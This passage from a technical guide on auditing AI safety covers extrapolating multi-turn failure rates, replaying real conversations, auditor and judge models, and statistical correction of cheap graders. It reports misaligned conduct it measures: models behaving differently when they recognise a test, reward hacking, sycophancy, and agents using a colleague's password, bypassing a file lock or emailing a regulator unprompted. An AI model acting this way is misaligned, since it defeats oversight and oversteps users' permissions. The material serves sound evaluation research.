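| 3 | 1,361 | 225 | 16.5% |

An evaluator who assumed the same chance of failure at every turn would have estimated that 60% of conversations fail by turn 3 if they used only the first turn, and 80% if they used the first two. The actual figure was 71.6%, so the first estimate would have been too low and the second too high.

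The chance of failure per turn normally falls when some conversations are riskier than others. Suppose half of the conversations have a 50% chance of failure at every turn and the other half have a 2% chance. The overall chance at turn 1 is 26%. Most of the risky conversations soon fail, so those that remain are mostly safe ones, and the chance falls to 18% at turn 2 and 12% at turn 3. By turn 10, 59% of conversations have failed, compared with 95% if the chance had stayed at 26%.

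This can't explain the rise at the second turn. If each conversation has a constant chance of an unsafe reply at every turn, the average chance among conversations that haven't yet had one can only fall. Either the follow-up messages must have been harder for the models to handle than the opening request, or the earlier exchange must have made unsafe replies more likely.

Suppose an evaluator wants to predict how often Grok 4.3 would fail within ten turns of this kind of conversation. It failed at the first turn in 74 of 500 conversations (14.8%), at the second in 92 of the remaining 426 (21.6%), and at the third in 12 of the remaining 334 (3.6%). By then 35.6% of conversations had failed. The prediction depends on what happens next:

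| Assumption about turns 4 to 10 | Conversations with a failure by turn 10 |
|---|---|
| The chance keeps falling as steeply as it did between turns 2 and 3 | 36% |
| The chance stays at 3.6% per turn | 50% |
| The chance returns to its average over the first three turns, 13.6% | 77% |

The first two assumptions are reasonable given the data, but they give results that differ by 14 points. An evaluator would arrive at the third by fitting a constant chance to the three-turn total. If a developer had set a limit of 40%, the model would pass under the first assumption and fail under the other two.

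Sampling error adds to this, because the 3.6% is based on 12 failures and has a 95% Wilson interval of 2.1% to 6.2%. Even if the chance stays constant from turn 3 onwards, the prediction for turn 10 could be anywhere from 44% to 59%.

Extrapolating to longer conversations works better with results from several lengths. If the chance of failure per turn in the companion study had stayed at its first-turn level, the failure rate at seven turns would have been 51%, but the measured rate was 28.1%. The average rates at successive lengths imply that the chance falls steadily, from 9.8% at the first turn to about 5.7% per turn over turns 2 and 3, then 3.4% over turns 4 and 5.

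An evaluator who has results only for one, three and five turns can estimate the failure rate at seven. They calculate the chance of a first failure over turns 2 and 3, and again over turns 4 and 5, then assume it falls by the same factor over turns 6 and 7. This predicts an average failure rate of 28.1% at seven turns, which matches the measured rate. For individual models, the prediction is off by 1.1 percentage points on average and by at most 2.7. Using the five-turn rates unchanged would give an average error of 3.2 points and a largest error of 6.6.

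This success covers only two extra turns and used about 1,300 dialogues per model at each length. It gives little reason to trust a prediction of turn 30 from turns 1 to 5, especially if the auditor changes its approach later in the conversation.

The judge must also record accurately when each dialogue first fails. Liao and colleagues report that only 16.4% of the failing seven-turn dialogues first became unsafe at turn 1. That is 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues, less than half the 9.8% failure rate they measured in one-turn dialogues with the same settings. A likely reason is that the judge read each dialogue as a whole and had to quote only one unsafe reply, so it may have missed earlier ones. Evaluators who plan to extrapolate should have the judge grade every reply separately, as Jamil and Schmitt did.

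Measuring the later turns directly is often inexpensive. At the prices in the worked example, 100 conversations of ten turns would cost about $35 and give a margin of at most 10 points, much narrower than the range of predictions for Grok. The evaluator can choose those conversations at random to check the short test, or use the short test first to select scenarios for a full audit.

### Conversations written in advance

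The target has no record of which replies it wrote. If an evaluator shows it a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to something dangerous, the target continues from there, even if it would never have agreed itself. The test then measures the target's behavior in a situation it might rarely or never reach. If the earlier replies come from a more cautious model, they may instead make the target look safer than it is.

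Jamil and Schmitt's results suggest that a model's earlier replies strongly affect its later ones. After an unsafe first reply, 88.8% of second replies were unsafe, compared with 53.7% after a safe one. Grok 4.3 alone also shows a gap (50.0% and 21.5%), so differences between models don't fully explain it. Part of the gap must come from the scenarios, because a scenario that produces one unsafe reply is likely to produce another. The gap is therefore a rough upper bound on how much a different first reply would change the second.

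Zhu and colleagues' dialogues show this problem clearly. Other models wrote them in advance, and the researchers edited out refusals, partly because a refusal in the history could remind the target of its safety rules. A target that would have refused at the second turn of a real conversation is therefore still tested on the eight-turn version. The 49.1% failure rate at eight turns measures how often targets fail when given a history without refusals. That is a useful stress test, but it does not estimate how often real eight-turn conversations would go wrong.

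Scripting only the user's messages in advance is a milder compromise. The target's own replies stay in the history, but the user can't react to them. Wang and colleagues note that a conversation can stop making sense when the model's answer differs from the one the script was written for.

Prewritten replies do have an advantage for comparing models. If each model writes its own first reply, the conversations differ from the second turn onwards. Jamil and Schmitt suggest that giving every model the same safe first reply would better isolate how it responds to follow-ups. An evaluator can therefore use a fixed history to find out which of two models handles a given situation better, but measuring a failure rate requires a history that the target would plausibly have produced.

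### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a version of this method that OpenAI developed using its own records. The company takes recent conversations with an existing model and removes details that identify the users. It cuts each conversation off at some point, possibly after several turns, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears.

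Replay avoids a weakness of invented scenarios. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* explains that developers usually build tests around failures they already have in mind, so the tests may be poor evidence of how common those failures are in ordinary use. A random sample of real conversations doesn't have this bias, and its realistic messages make it harder for the target to recognise that it is being tested.

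The method also produces a forecast that OpenAI can check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tried the method on four models and compared the predicted rates with measurements of real traffic after release. Replay was also enough to identify the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period it studied.

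The choice of conversations affects the forecast. A sample from many months covers more situations and evens out seasonal changes, while a recent one is closer to what users will ask after the release. OpenAI's results suggest that using only the most recent traffic may reduce the error. Misbehaviour rates also varied substantially within the life of a single model, so even a perfect replay of last month's conversations could mispredict next month's rate.

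In replay, the target still responds to a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies. This probably causes less error when a developer tests a new version on conversations with its predecessor, because the two are likely to write similar replies. It could cause much more when an evaluator tests one company's model on conversations with another company's. Comparing forecasts with traffic after release captures this error, but can't separate it from the effect of changes in what users ask.

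Replaying one reply also doesn't show what the user would have said next. If a new model encourages a user slightly more at each turn and the user becomes more extreme in response, each replayed reply still starts from a conversation in which this didn't happen. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting the conversation continue for a few turns after the replayed part, but then someone or something has to play the user.

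Outside evaluators can use public collections of conversations instead of production data. OpenAI tested this substitute with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to share. Five recent OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to every conversation, graders checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI compared the results against recent production data. OpenAI expected some error because people may be less willing to share sensitive conversations and because AI use has changed since the collection began.

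To measure the effect of borrowed replies, an evaluator can hold conversations with the target using fixed user messages, then show it the same messages with another model's earlier replies and compare the failure rates for the final reply. If the verdict differs between the two versions in 20% of scenarios, the evaluator needs about 149 scenarios, by the formula for paired comparisons, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. If borrowed replies do make a difference, the evaluator can still use them to compare models in the same situation, but should estimate failure rates from conversations in which the target wrote its own replies.

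## Letting a model ask the questions

Using a language model as the auditor makes follow-up questions easy to ask, but it also adds a second model whose choices affect the result. If a target scores worse in one audit than in another, the difference may come from the auditor.

### Free search and repeatable comparison

An auditor that can invent settings and change tactics is well suited to discovery, but comparing models requires a repeatable test in which only the target changes. Auditing tools differ in how much of the test they fix in advance.

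Petri gives the auditor the most freedom. Petri Bloom, the add-on that generates scenarios from a description of a behaviour, sets more in advance. The evaluator can write the description or pick one of more than 20 built-in behaviours, and can edit the scenarios before running them. Petri Bloom also generates a detailed 1-to-10 scoring guide for the behaviour. Meridian Labs recommends Petri for exploration and for testing specific scenarios, and Petri Bloom for studying one kind of behaviour in depth and for reproducible comparisons. An evaluator who compares models with Petri Bloom should generate the scenarios once and reuse them, because generating them again would produce different ones.

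SimpleAudit, the tool from Gautam and colleagues, fixes the most settings, including the scoring guide and the number of reruns. The judge gives each conversation a severity score from 0 (critical failure) to 4 (pass), and SimpleAudit converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. It reports the share of critical failures separately because the average can be good even when a few conversations are very bad.

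| | Petri | Petri Bloom | SimpleAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Supplied or written by hand | Generated from a description of a behaviour | Fixed set |
| Turn limit | 30 by default | 15 by default | Fixed for each test |
| Rollback | Yes | Off by default | No |
| Judge's scores | 38 dimensions | The chosen behaviour, realism and awareness of being tested | One severity level |

The Petri Bloom defaults come from Meridian Labs' *Evaluation*. Even SimpleAudit's auditor adapts its questions to each target.

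### Testing an auditing tool without an answer key

Gautam and colleagues could not check SimpleAudit's scores against a labelled Norwegian safety test because none existed. They instead required that the tool give lower scores to models known to be less safe, that its scores depend more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and that reruns give similar scores.

Gautam and colleagues used eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. The targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), each in an ordinary version and one with the tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. The auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 122 billion parameters, always at least as large as the target. The researchers ran each combination ten times and had judges of different sizes grade the same transcripts.

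AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separated the two versions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than guessing, and 1 means complete separation. With the largest model as both auditor and judge, the values were 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three target sizes. Ten runs of each version form 100 pairs, so 0.98 means the ordinary model scored higher in the equivalent of 98 of them. When the auditor and judge were each one of the two larger models, every value was between 0.89 and 1.00.

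The second check divided the variation in scores between the three roles. For each role, Gautam and colleagues calculated partial eta squared:

variation due to the role / (variation due to the role + unexplained variation).

The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values needn't add up to 1, because each has its own denominator. They imply that the choice of target caused about 2.7 times as much variation as the choice of auditor. However, half the targets had lost their refusals, so the targets differed unusually from each other. Among the ordinary models alone, the ratio was about 2.2. When the researchers also used GPT-5 as auditor and judge, the target's value fell to 0.46 and the auditor's rose to 0.39, a ratio of 1.3.

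For the third check, they compared the score from a few runs with the score from all ten. For ordinary targets, the typical gap in a scenario's score fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. This drop isn't evidence of stability, because the nine runs are part of the same ten. Leaving out one run moves the ten-run average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, so however noisy the scores were, the nine-run gap would be a ninth of the one-run gap, and 8.3 divided by 9 is about 0.9.

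If the runs are independent and their scores roughly follow a bell curve, the ten-run score for a scenario typically differs from the score that unlimited runs would give by a third of 8.3, or about 2.8 points. Averaging over eight scenarios reduces this gap to about one point if the scenarios vary independently. Ten reruns are therefore probably enough to detect differences of five points or more on these eight scenarios, but they don't show how the models would do on others.

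The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, was unsuitable for finding serious failures. It gave a low severity rating or a pass to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 rated critical or high. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded the same transcripts again. Gautam and colleagues advise against choosing a judge by rank agreement alone, because a judge can rank the models correctly while missing many of their worst failures.

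### Why a judge's bias cancels and an auditor's does not

If a perfect judge would give two models 70 and 50, a judge that is ten points too strict would give them 60 and 40. Both of the strict judge's scores are wrong, but the difference is still 20 points because the same error is in both scores and cancels when the evaluator subtracts them.

The judge's bias cancels only partly if its errors depend on the transcript. Suppose two models have severe failures in 20% and 10% of conversations, and the judge misses 44% of them for both. The measured rates are 11.2% and 5.6%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, but the order is still correct. If the judge is more lenient towards one model's writing style, even the order can be wrong. Gautam and colleagues found that when their larger judges disagreed, it was mostly by one severity level, so they expect most of the bias to cancel, but they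 did not measure how much does.

A different auditor holds a different conversation, with other requests and other kinds of pressure, rather than just grading the same one more harshly. The two targets may differ in how well they withstand that pressure. A weak auditor may never push hard enough to make either model fail, so both get high scores. A very strong one may make both fail almost every time. In either case, the gap between the models' scores disappears, and subtraction can't recover it.

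In the SimpleAudit study, a stronger auditor made it harder to distinguish ordinary models from altered ones. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, replacing the auditor of the same size with the largest local one lowered AUROC from 0.97 to 0.89 for the smallest targets and from 0.995 to 0.905 for the middle ones. The stronger auditor lowered the ordinary models' scores towards those of the altered models, which were already near the bottom of the scale. With GPT-5 as auditor, the differences between the ordinary models nearly vanished. An auditor can therefore be useless for comparing models even if it is excellent at finding problems, and Gautam and colleagues recommend matching the auditor's capability to that of the targets.

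### What the study leaves unproved

The altered models differ from the ordinary ones in a large and specific way, so a tool that can tell them apart may still fail to separate two successive versions of one model, or to measure behaviour that has little to do with refusing, such as flattery. All the local models belong to one family, and GPT-5 rather than people supplied the reference grades. These checks can't reveal a blind spot shared by the auditor, the target and the judge.

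The study's main experiment also used the same eight scenarios throughout, so its results don't show how much the scores depend on the choice of scenarios. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues ran several models on four Norwegian and three English scenario sets with the same judge. On the Norwegian sets, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 44 and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42. On the English sets, Gemma scored 22 and Qwen scored 79. A ranking of models on one scenario set may therefore not apply to another.

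To show how a public agency might use the results, they compared Gemma 3 with another model, Borealis, on 36 Norwegian scenarios with five turns and ten reruns. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 43.7 and Gemma 37.6, and Borealis had critical failures in 15.3% of conversations against Gemma's 22.8%. But on the scenarios about language, Borealis's critical failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's. Although Borealis was safer overall, it passed only 21.7% of conversations, so it was still not safe enough to use.

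Petri passed the same three checks when Gautam and colleagues used its score for concerning behaviour. Many of its other dimensions were no use for comparing these models, because 13 of the 38 never registered anything and 8 more registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts. The score for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended strongly on the target, but it mostly reflected model size and separated the ordinary from the altered models with an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.83. An evaluator who wants to compare models with Petri should choose the dimension before seeing the results, because with 38 to pick from, almost any model is likely to compare well on at least one.

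### Giving the auditor more information

An auditor might do better if given real material to build on or information about the target's past behaviour. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested both ideas with Petri on coding agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. They ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target, behaviour and type of extra information. Three judges from other model families scored the transcripts from 1 to 10.

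The first kind of information was a real codebase, the source files of a software project. It had no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions. It did affect reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. With Grok as auditor, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for Grok and from 3.9 to 1.8 for DeepSeek. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, scores started below 2, so they had little room to fall. The reduction also appeared for three of the four pairs of auditor and target when the researchers used another team's scenarios and a library of codebases. With that team's own yes-or-no grading, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

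There are two possible explanations for the lower scores. The codebase may have tied the auditor to a setting that was poorly suited to provoking the behaviour, which would make the audit less sensitive. Or it may have made the task look like real work, in which the target is less likely to take shortcuts, which would make the audit more accurate. The judges rated the scenarios as more realistic in the two pairs where the scores fell, but this is compatible with both explanations.

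The second kind of information was transcripts from a benchmark for a similar behaviour, showing when the same target had and had not misbehaved. Reward hacking rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But the auditor had also received the benchmark's abstract to explain the transcripts, and most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone. The auditor had apparently learned what sort of impossible task to set from the abstract, rather than the target's habits from the transcripts. With the other team's scenarios and the same judges, the transcripts had no effect. Better-organised records, such as ones that mark where a target almost misbehaved, might still help.

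For an evaluator, the size of these shifts matters more than their direction. One paragraph of background changed the measured behaviour more than replacing the target model did, so the auditor's instructions and materials have to stay the same throughout a comparison.

### When the target recognises a test

A target that recognises an audit may behave better than usual because its training has rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests. It may also behave worse, because it has less reason to avoid harming the company, the files and the customers if it concludes that they are invented.

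*Value Leakage* (2026) provides direct evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers measured how far models' own values biased their answers in one task, then repeated the task with an added sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. The models mentioned being tested more often, and their bias fell greatly. This also suggests that they had not been treating the original prompt as a test, since otherwise the added sentence would have made little difference. However, an explicit notice is a stronger signal than an implausible detail, so models that only suspect a test may change their behaviour less.

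Evaluators can count how often a target mentions that it may be in a test, but this probably underestimates recognition, because a target can notice without saying so. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore also used the *realism win rate*. They showed the target model an audit transcript and a transcript from real use, asked it which was more realistic, and counted how often it chose the audit. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. This comparison probably overestimates recognition, because a model may spot differences when asked that it would not have noticed during a task.

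Their first technique, critique refinement, uses more computation on each of the auditor's messages. The auditor writes four versions. In each of two rounds, a copy of the target model criticises every version for looking like a test, and the auditor revises it. A copy of the target then compares the versions in pairs until one is left, and the auditor sends that one. Before the target replies, each turn takes 12 calls to the auditor, plus 8 calls to the copy for criticism and 11 for comparisons.

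| Target | Realism win rate: ordinary Petri | With refinement | Cost per audit: ordinary Petri | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

The refined audits cost 18 to 29 times as much, and all four targets could still usually recognise them. The $1,658 audit in the worked example would cost about $30,000 to $48,000 at those multiples. These costs assume efficient caching. The researchers' own code wasted much of the cache, and they actually spent up to $79 per audit.

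Criticism produced most of the gain. For Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of criticism on a single version raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised versions barely changed it. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest saving money by refining only the few turns that matter most, but they did not test this.

Some of the audits became more realistic by moving away from what they were meant to test. On a scale from 0 to 1, faithfulness to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other models. The gain in realism remained among audits that had stayed close to the scenario.

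Realistic audits also brought out different behaviours. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet, Opus and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary Petri audits, GPT-5.5 often responded to blunt provocation with drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits did not contain this provocation. Sonnet refused obviously harmful requests in the ordinary audits but complied when the harm was part of routine work. The crudeness of the scenarios could therefore affect how these models compare.

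An evaluator can instead spend the same budget on more attempts. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave an ordinary auditor 235 turns and let it roll back, its most successful attempt usually brought out more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did. But for Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic attempt had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for refinement. Later attempts also drifted from the scenario. More attempts are better for finding concerning behaviour, while refinement makes more sense if the evaluator suspects that the target behaves well only in tests.

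The second technique, called DISH, runs the target inside the software that coding agents normally use, such as Claude Code, so the system message and tool definitions are real. The auditor still invents the results of the tool calls. On 24 coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only to 2 or 3% for the four other targets. The gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet and GPT-5.5, and the targets' outputs mentioned being tested about as often as before. Adding four rounds of criticism to DISH gave the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. DISH alone needs no extra drafts or critics, so most of the added work is probably engineering, but it helps only with agents that run in such software.

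A cheaper way to make an audit realistic is to start from a real conversation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, researchers cut public coding sessions off partway and had DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, continue as the user for at most three exchanges. The transcripts had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for Petri audits built from scratch. A different judge produced these figures, so they can't be compared with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues. The 42% is also inflated, because much of each transcript came from a real session. A scan flagged the target as possibly aware of being tested in only 5 of 900 audits, and in 1 of 100 unaltered sessions.

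The short continuations were enough to show differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's password, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to get around a lock on a file, and Kimi K3 was the most likely to change code when the user had only asked a question. If an evaluator had tested only one of these situations, the model they named as the worst would have depended on which one they tested.

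### Choosing the set-up

An evaluator who wants to discover new behaviour should use the strongest auditor available and allow rollback. An evaluator with access to the target's activations can also use them to guide the search. Extra background material is worth trying, as long as nobody treats the resulting scores as failure rates.

To compare models, the evaluator should fix the scenarios, turn limit, main score and auditor's materials before looking at any rankings. The choice of auditor deserves the most care, even though the auditor is often the largest cost and it is tempting to save money there. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting several auditors. A good auditor gives a range of scores on models already known to differ, rather than making nearly all of them pass or fail. Gautam and colleagues suggest using the same model as auditor and judge by default, since a stronger judge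 adds little to a comparison. The evaluator can use a smaller judge if it still catches severe failures, or correct its errors statistically.

A comparison that will continue for years also needs an auditor that will remain available. Companies update and withdraw the models they sell access to, while a model stored on the evaluator's own computers stays the same. However, a fixed auditor may become too weak for newer targets. The evaluator can then run the old and new auditors on the same targets before switching.

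### Signs of a failed audit

A conversation that keeps repeating itself may never reach the situation it was supposed to test. The target then gets a good score without having faced any temptation to misbehave. Meridian Labs advises dropping or rerunning audits that Petri flags for looping or for an incoherent set-up, and checking these flags for every model in a comparison. If one model's audits fail more often than another's, the difference in their scores may have nothing to do with safety.

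Auditor models sometimes refuse to run an audit. In Slater and colleagues' tests of harmful compliance, safety filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk unless it had the codebase, and the researchers had to exclude all of its audits of that behaviour from their analysis. Refusals are most likely in the most dangerous scenarios, so an evaluator who drops the blocked conversations will make the target look safer than it is. When a judge model refused to grade a transcript, Ahlqvist and colleagues removed that scenario from every condition they were comparing, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves the scenario untested.

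A technical fault can look like a perfect result. In one of Slater and colleagues' audits, the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text instead of executing them. No conversation took place, so the judges gave the lowest possible score for misbehaviour. Reading a few of the cleanest transcripts as well as the worst ones will catch such errors.

Finally, the evaluator can repeat part of the audit with a different auditor. When Slater and colleagues tested sycophancy without extra information, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 2.4 points worse than Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, and 5.1 points worse with Grok as auditor. This change of 2.7 points is larger than its 95% margin of about 1.7. DeepSeek scored worse with both auditors, so the conclusion that it is more sycophantic is fairly safe, but the size of the difference depends on the auditor. If the order of the models reverses when the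 auditor changes, the evaluator should report both results and not claim that either model is safer.

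## Grading cheaply and correcting the errors

An evaluator can give the same finished transcript to a cheap judge and a better one and see where they disagree. The large saving comes from replacing human graders, who would cost about $65,000 in the worked example, at 46 minutes per transcript and $50 an hour, while the Opus judge costs $238. In the methods below, a model grades everything, and the evaluator uses a few hundred careful grades, usually from people, to correct the model's errors.

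### How a cheap judge distorts a failure rate

A judge's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of true failures it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of non-failures it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

The first term counts the failures it catches and the second counts its false alarms. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this gives:

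| True failure rate | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |

A model that fails five times as often as another (5% against 1%) appears to fail only 1.6 times as often.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

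With the exact sensitivity and specificity, a flagged share of 9.25% converts to a true rate of 5%. But the evaluator has to estimate both numbers, and a small error in specificity changes the answer a lot. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 97%, the corrected rate is 7.2%. At 93% it is 2.7%, and at 90% it is negative. Small errors are likely, because a specificity of 95% measured on 190 harmless transcripts has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

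An error in the specificity changes the corrected rate by the error times (1 − p)/(Se + Sp − 1), a factor of about 1.1 in this example. For an error in the sensitivity, the factor is p/(Se + Sp − 1), or 0.06. When failures are rare, the specificity matters far more, because nearly all transcripts are harmless and any harmless transcript can produce a false alarm. If the true failure rate is 1%, an error of 1.6 points in the specificity is larger than the rate.

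A poor judge also makes the denominator small, which enlarges every error. The smallest SimpleAudit judge missed 44% of severe failures, so its denominator would be at most 0.56.

### Correcting with a random sample

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average directly without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The cheap judge grades N transcripts. Both judges grade another n transcripts, drawn at random from the same population. With 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

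average cheap grade on the N + average of (careful grade − cheap grade) on the n.

If the cheap judge flags four percentage points too many transcripts in the sample of n, the evaluator subtracts four points from its result on the N. On average this gives the careful judge's failure rate, however bad the cheap judge is, as long as the n transcripts are a random sample. The two parts come from separate transcripts, so their variances add:

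variance = Var(cheap) / N + Var(careful − cheap) / n.

Suppose N is 5,000, n is 200, and the careful judge finds 14 failures in the 200. Those 200 grades alone give a failure rate of 7% with a standard error of √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200), or 1.8 points. The table shows what two cheap judges would add. The shares of the 5,000 that they flag are assumed.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed, of 14 | 2 | 1 |
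| Harmless transcripts flagged, of 186 | 10 | 2 |
| Average of careful − cheap | −4 points | −0.5 points |
| Share flagged among the 5,000 | 12% | 8% |
| Corrected failure rate | 8% | 7.5% |
| Standard error | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |

For judge A, the difference between the two grades is 1 or −1 in 12 of the 200 transcripts and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 12/200 − 0.04² = 0.0584, so the standard error is

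√(0.12 × 0.88 / 5,000 + 0.0584 / 200) = 0.018.

The 5,000 cheap grades add nothing in this case. But for judge B, the variance of the difference is only 0.015, so the standard error falls by half. Reaching the same precision without cheap grades would take more than 700 careful grades.

The gain therefore depends on how often the judges disagree, compared with how often failures occur. Judge A disagrees with the careful judge on 12 transcripts, almost as many as there are failures. It is right on 94% of the transcripts, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 93%. More cheap grades would not help either, because judge A's standard error would be 1.7 points even with an unlimited number of them.

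A version called PPI++ reduces the harm from a poor judge by giving the cheap grades a weight λ:

estimate = careful average on the n + λ × (cheap average on the N − cheap average on the n).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the cheap judge. The evaluator estimates the best weight from the transcripts that both judges graded. The variance is then

Var(careful) / n × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)),

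where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' grades. For judge A, ρ is 0.66 and the best weight is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error from 1.8 to 1.4 points. Judge B is already close to its best weight, so it gains little.

Even the best weight helps little when failures are rare. Suppose that failures occur in 1% of transcripts and the judge has the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity used above. Compared with using the careful grades alone, the original method would more than double the standard error, while the best weight would reduce it by only about 7%, because most of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

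The standard error is uncertain when the judges rarely disagree. Judge B's standard error of 0.9 points is based on three disagreements in 200 transcripts. The 95% Wilson interval for the disagreement rate is 0.5% to 4.3%, and at 4.3% the standard error would be about 1.5 points. If the audit includes reruns, the evaluator also has to treat all the runs of a scenario as one group.

### Using scores instead of verdicts

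Judges in tools such as Petri give scores, and turning a score into a pass or a failure loses information. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, keep the scores and fit a curve that predicts the careful score from the cheap one. They then add the average remaining error, as in PPI. The curve can also account for the reply's length, because model judges often favour long replies.

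The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five model configurations answered every prompt, including one instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score, was the careful one.

Confidence intervals from the judge's raw scores never contained the true value, because they accounted for sampling error but ignored the judge's bias. Intervals from the calibrated method with error correction contained it about 95% of the time, as intended, and the typical error fell from 8.3 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The intervals also have to allow for uncertainty in the fitted curve, since those that treated the curve as exact contained the true value only 15 to 52% of the time.

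The gain for rankings was smaller. Raw scores ordered 90.9% of configuration pairs correctly, and calibrated scores that allowed for length ordered 94.4% correctly. Using all the prompts, with careful scores for 5% of them, raised this to 99% at a fourteenth of the cost of grading everything with GPT-5. That cost excludes the extra careful scores needed to check the calibration on each configuration. The ranking was also fairly easy, because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful configuration.

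Landesberg and Narayan also compared calibration with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 preference verdicts from Chatbot Arena. The 95% margin of error was 1.5 points with calibration and 13.6 points with Rogan–Gladen. The judge was weak, with the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula averaging 0.41, and that correction used only the judge's verdicts.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate was more accurate than the calibrated estimate when the calibration sample was unrepresentative. The true share of verdicts for one side was about 51%. When the calibration sample had a share of 30%, the calibrated estimate was 14 points too low, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate was off by less than one point on average. Rogan–Gladen uses sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how many failures the sample contains, provided the failures are typical. An evaluator who has carefully graded mainly suspicious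 transcripts can't treat those grades as a random sample in PPI, but weighting each grade by the inverse of its chance of selection is an alternative to Rogan–Gladen that also solves the problem.

### Reusing a correction for another model

An evaluator who compares several models will want to correct the judge once and reuse the correction. This works only if the judge makes the same average error on every model. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their curve on one configuration and tested whether the remaining error averaged zero on each of the others. Three passed, but the predicted scores for the unhelpful configuration were 31 points too high, even though it still ranked last.

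Judge models can also overrate their own output. In a programming experiment, GPT-4o mini predicted whether code would pass its tests. Its predictions, calibrated on code from GPT-4o, overestimated GPT-4o mini's own pass rate by 6.5 points. Anyone who uses the same model as judge and target should therefore check the calibration separately on that model's output.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 careful grades per model for this check. That is enough to catch large shifts like the one on the unhelpful configuration, but not small ones. With a judge as noisy as judge A and 100 careful grades, the estimate of the average error has a 95% margin of 4.7 points. If two models' failure rates differ by three points, a shift in the judge's error could account for the whole difference without being detected. For a close comparison, the evaluator should estimate a separate correction for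 each model and include its uncertainty in the result.

### Dividing the budget between cheap and careful grades

More cheap grades reduce one part of the variance and more careful grades reduce the other. If n is the number of cheap grades, m the number of careful ones, and c and C their prices, the variance and the budget are

variance = E/n + K/m, budget = cn + Cm,

where E measures how much the cheap results vary between items and K measures the uncertainty in the correction. The variance is smallest when

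m/n = √(c/C) × √(K/E).

The best number of careful grades per cheap grade is inversely proportional to the square root of their relative price, so it changes less than the price does. If careful grades become 100 times as expensive, the evaluator should buy a tenth as many per cheap grade.

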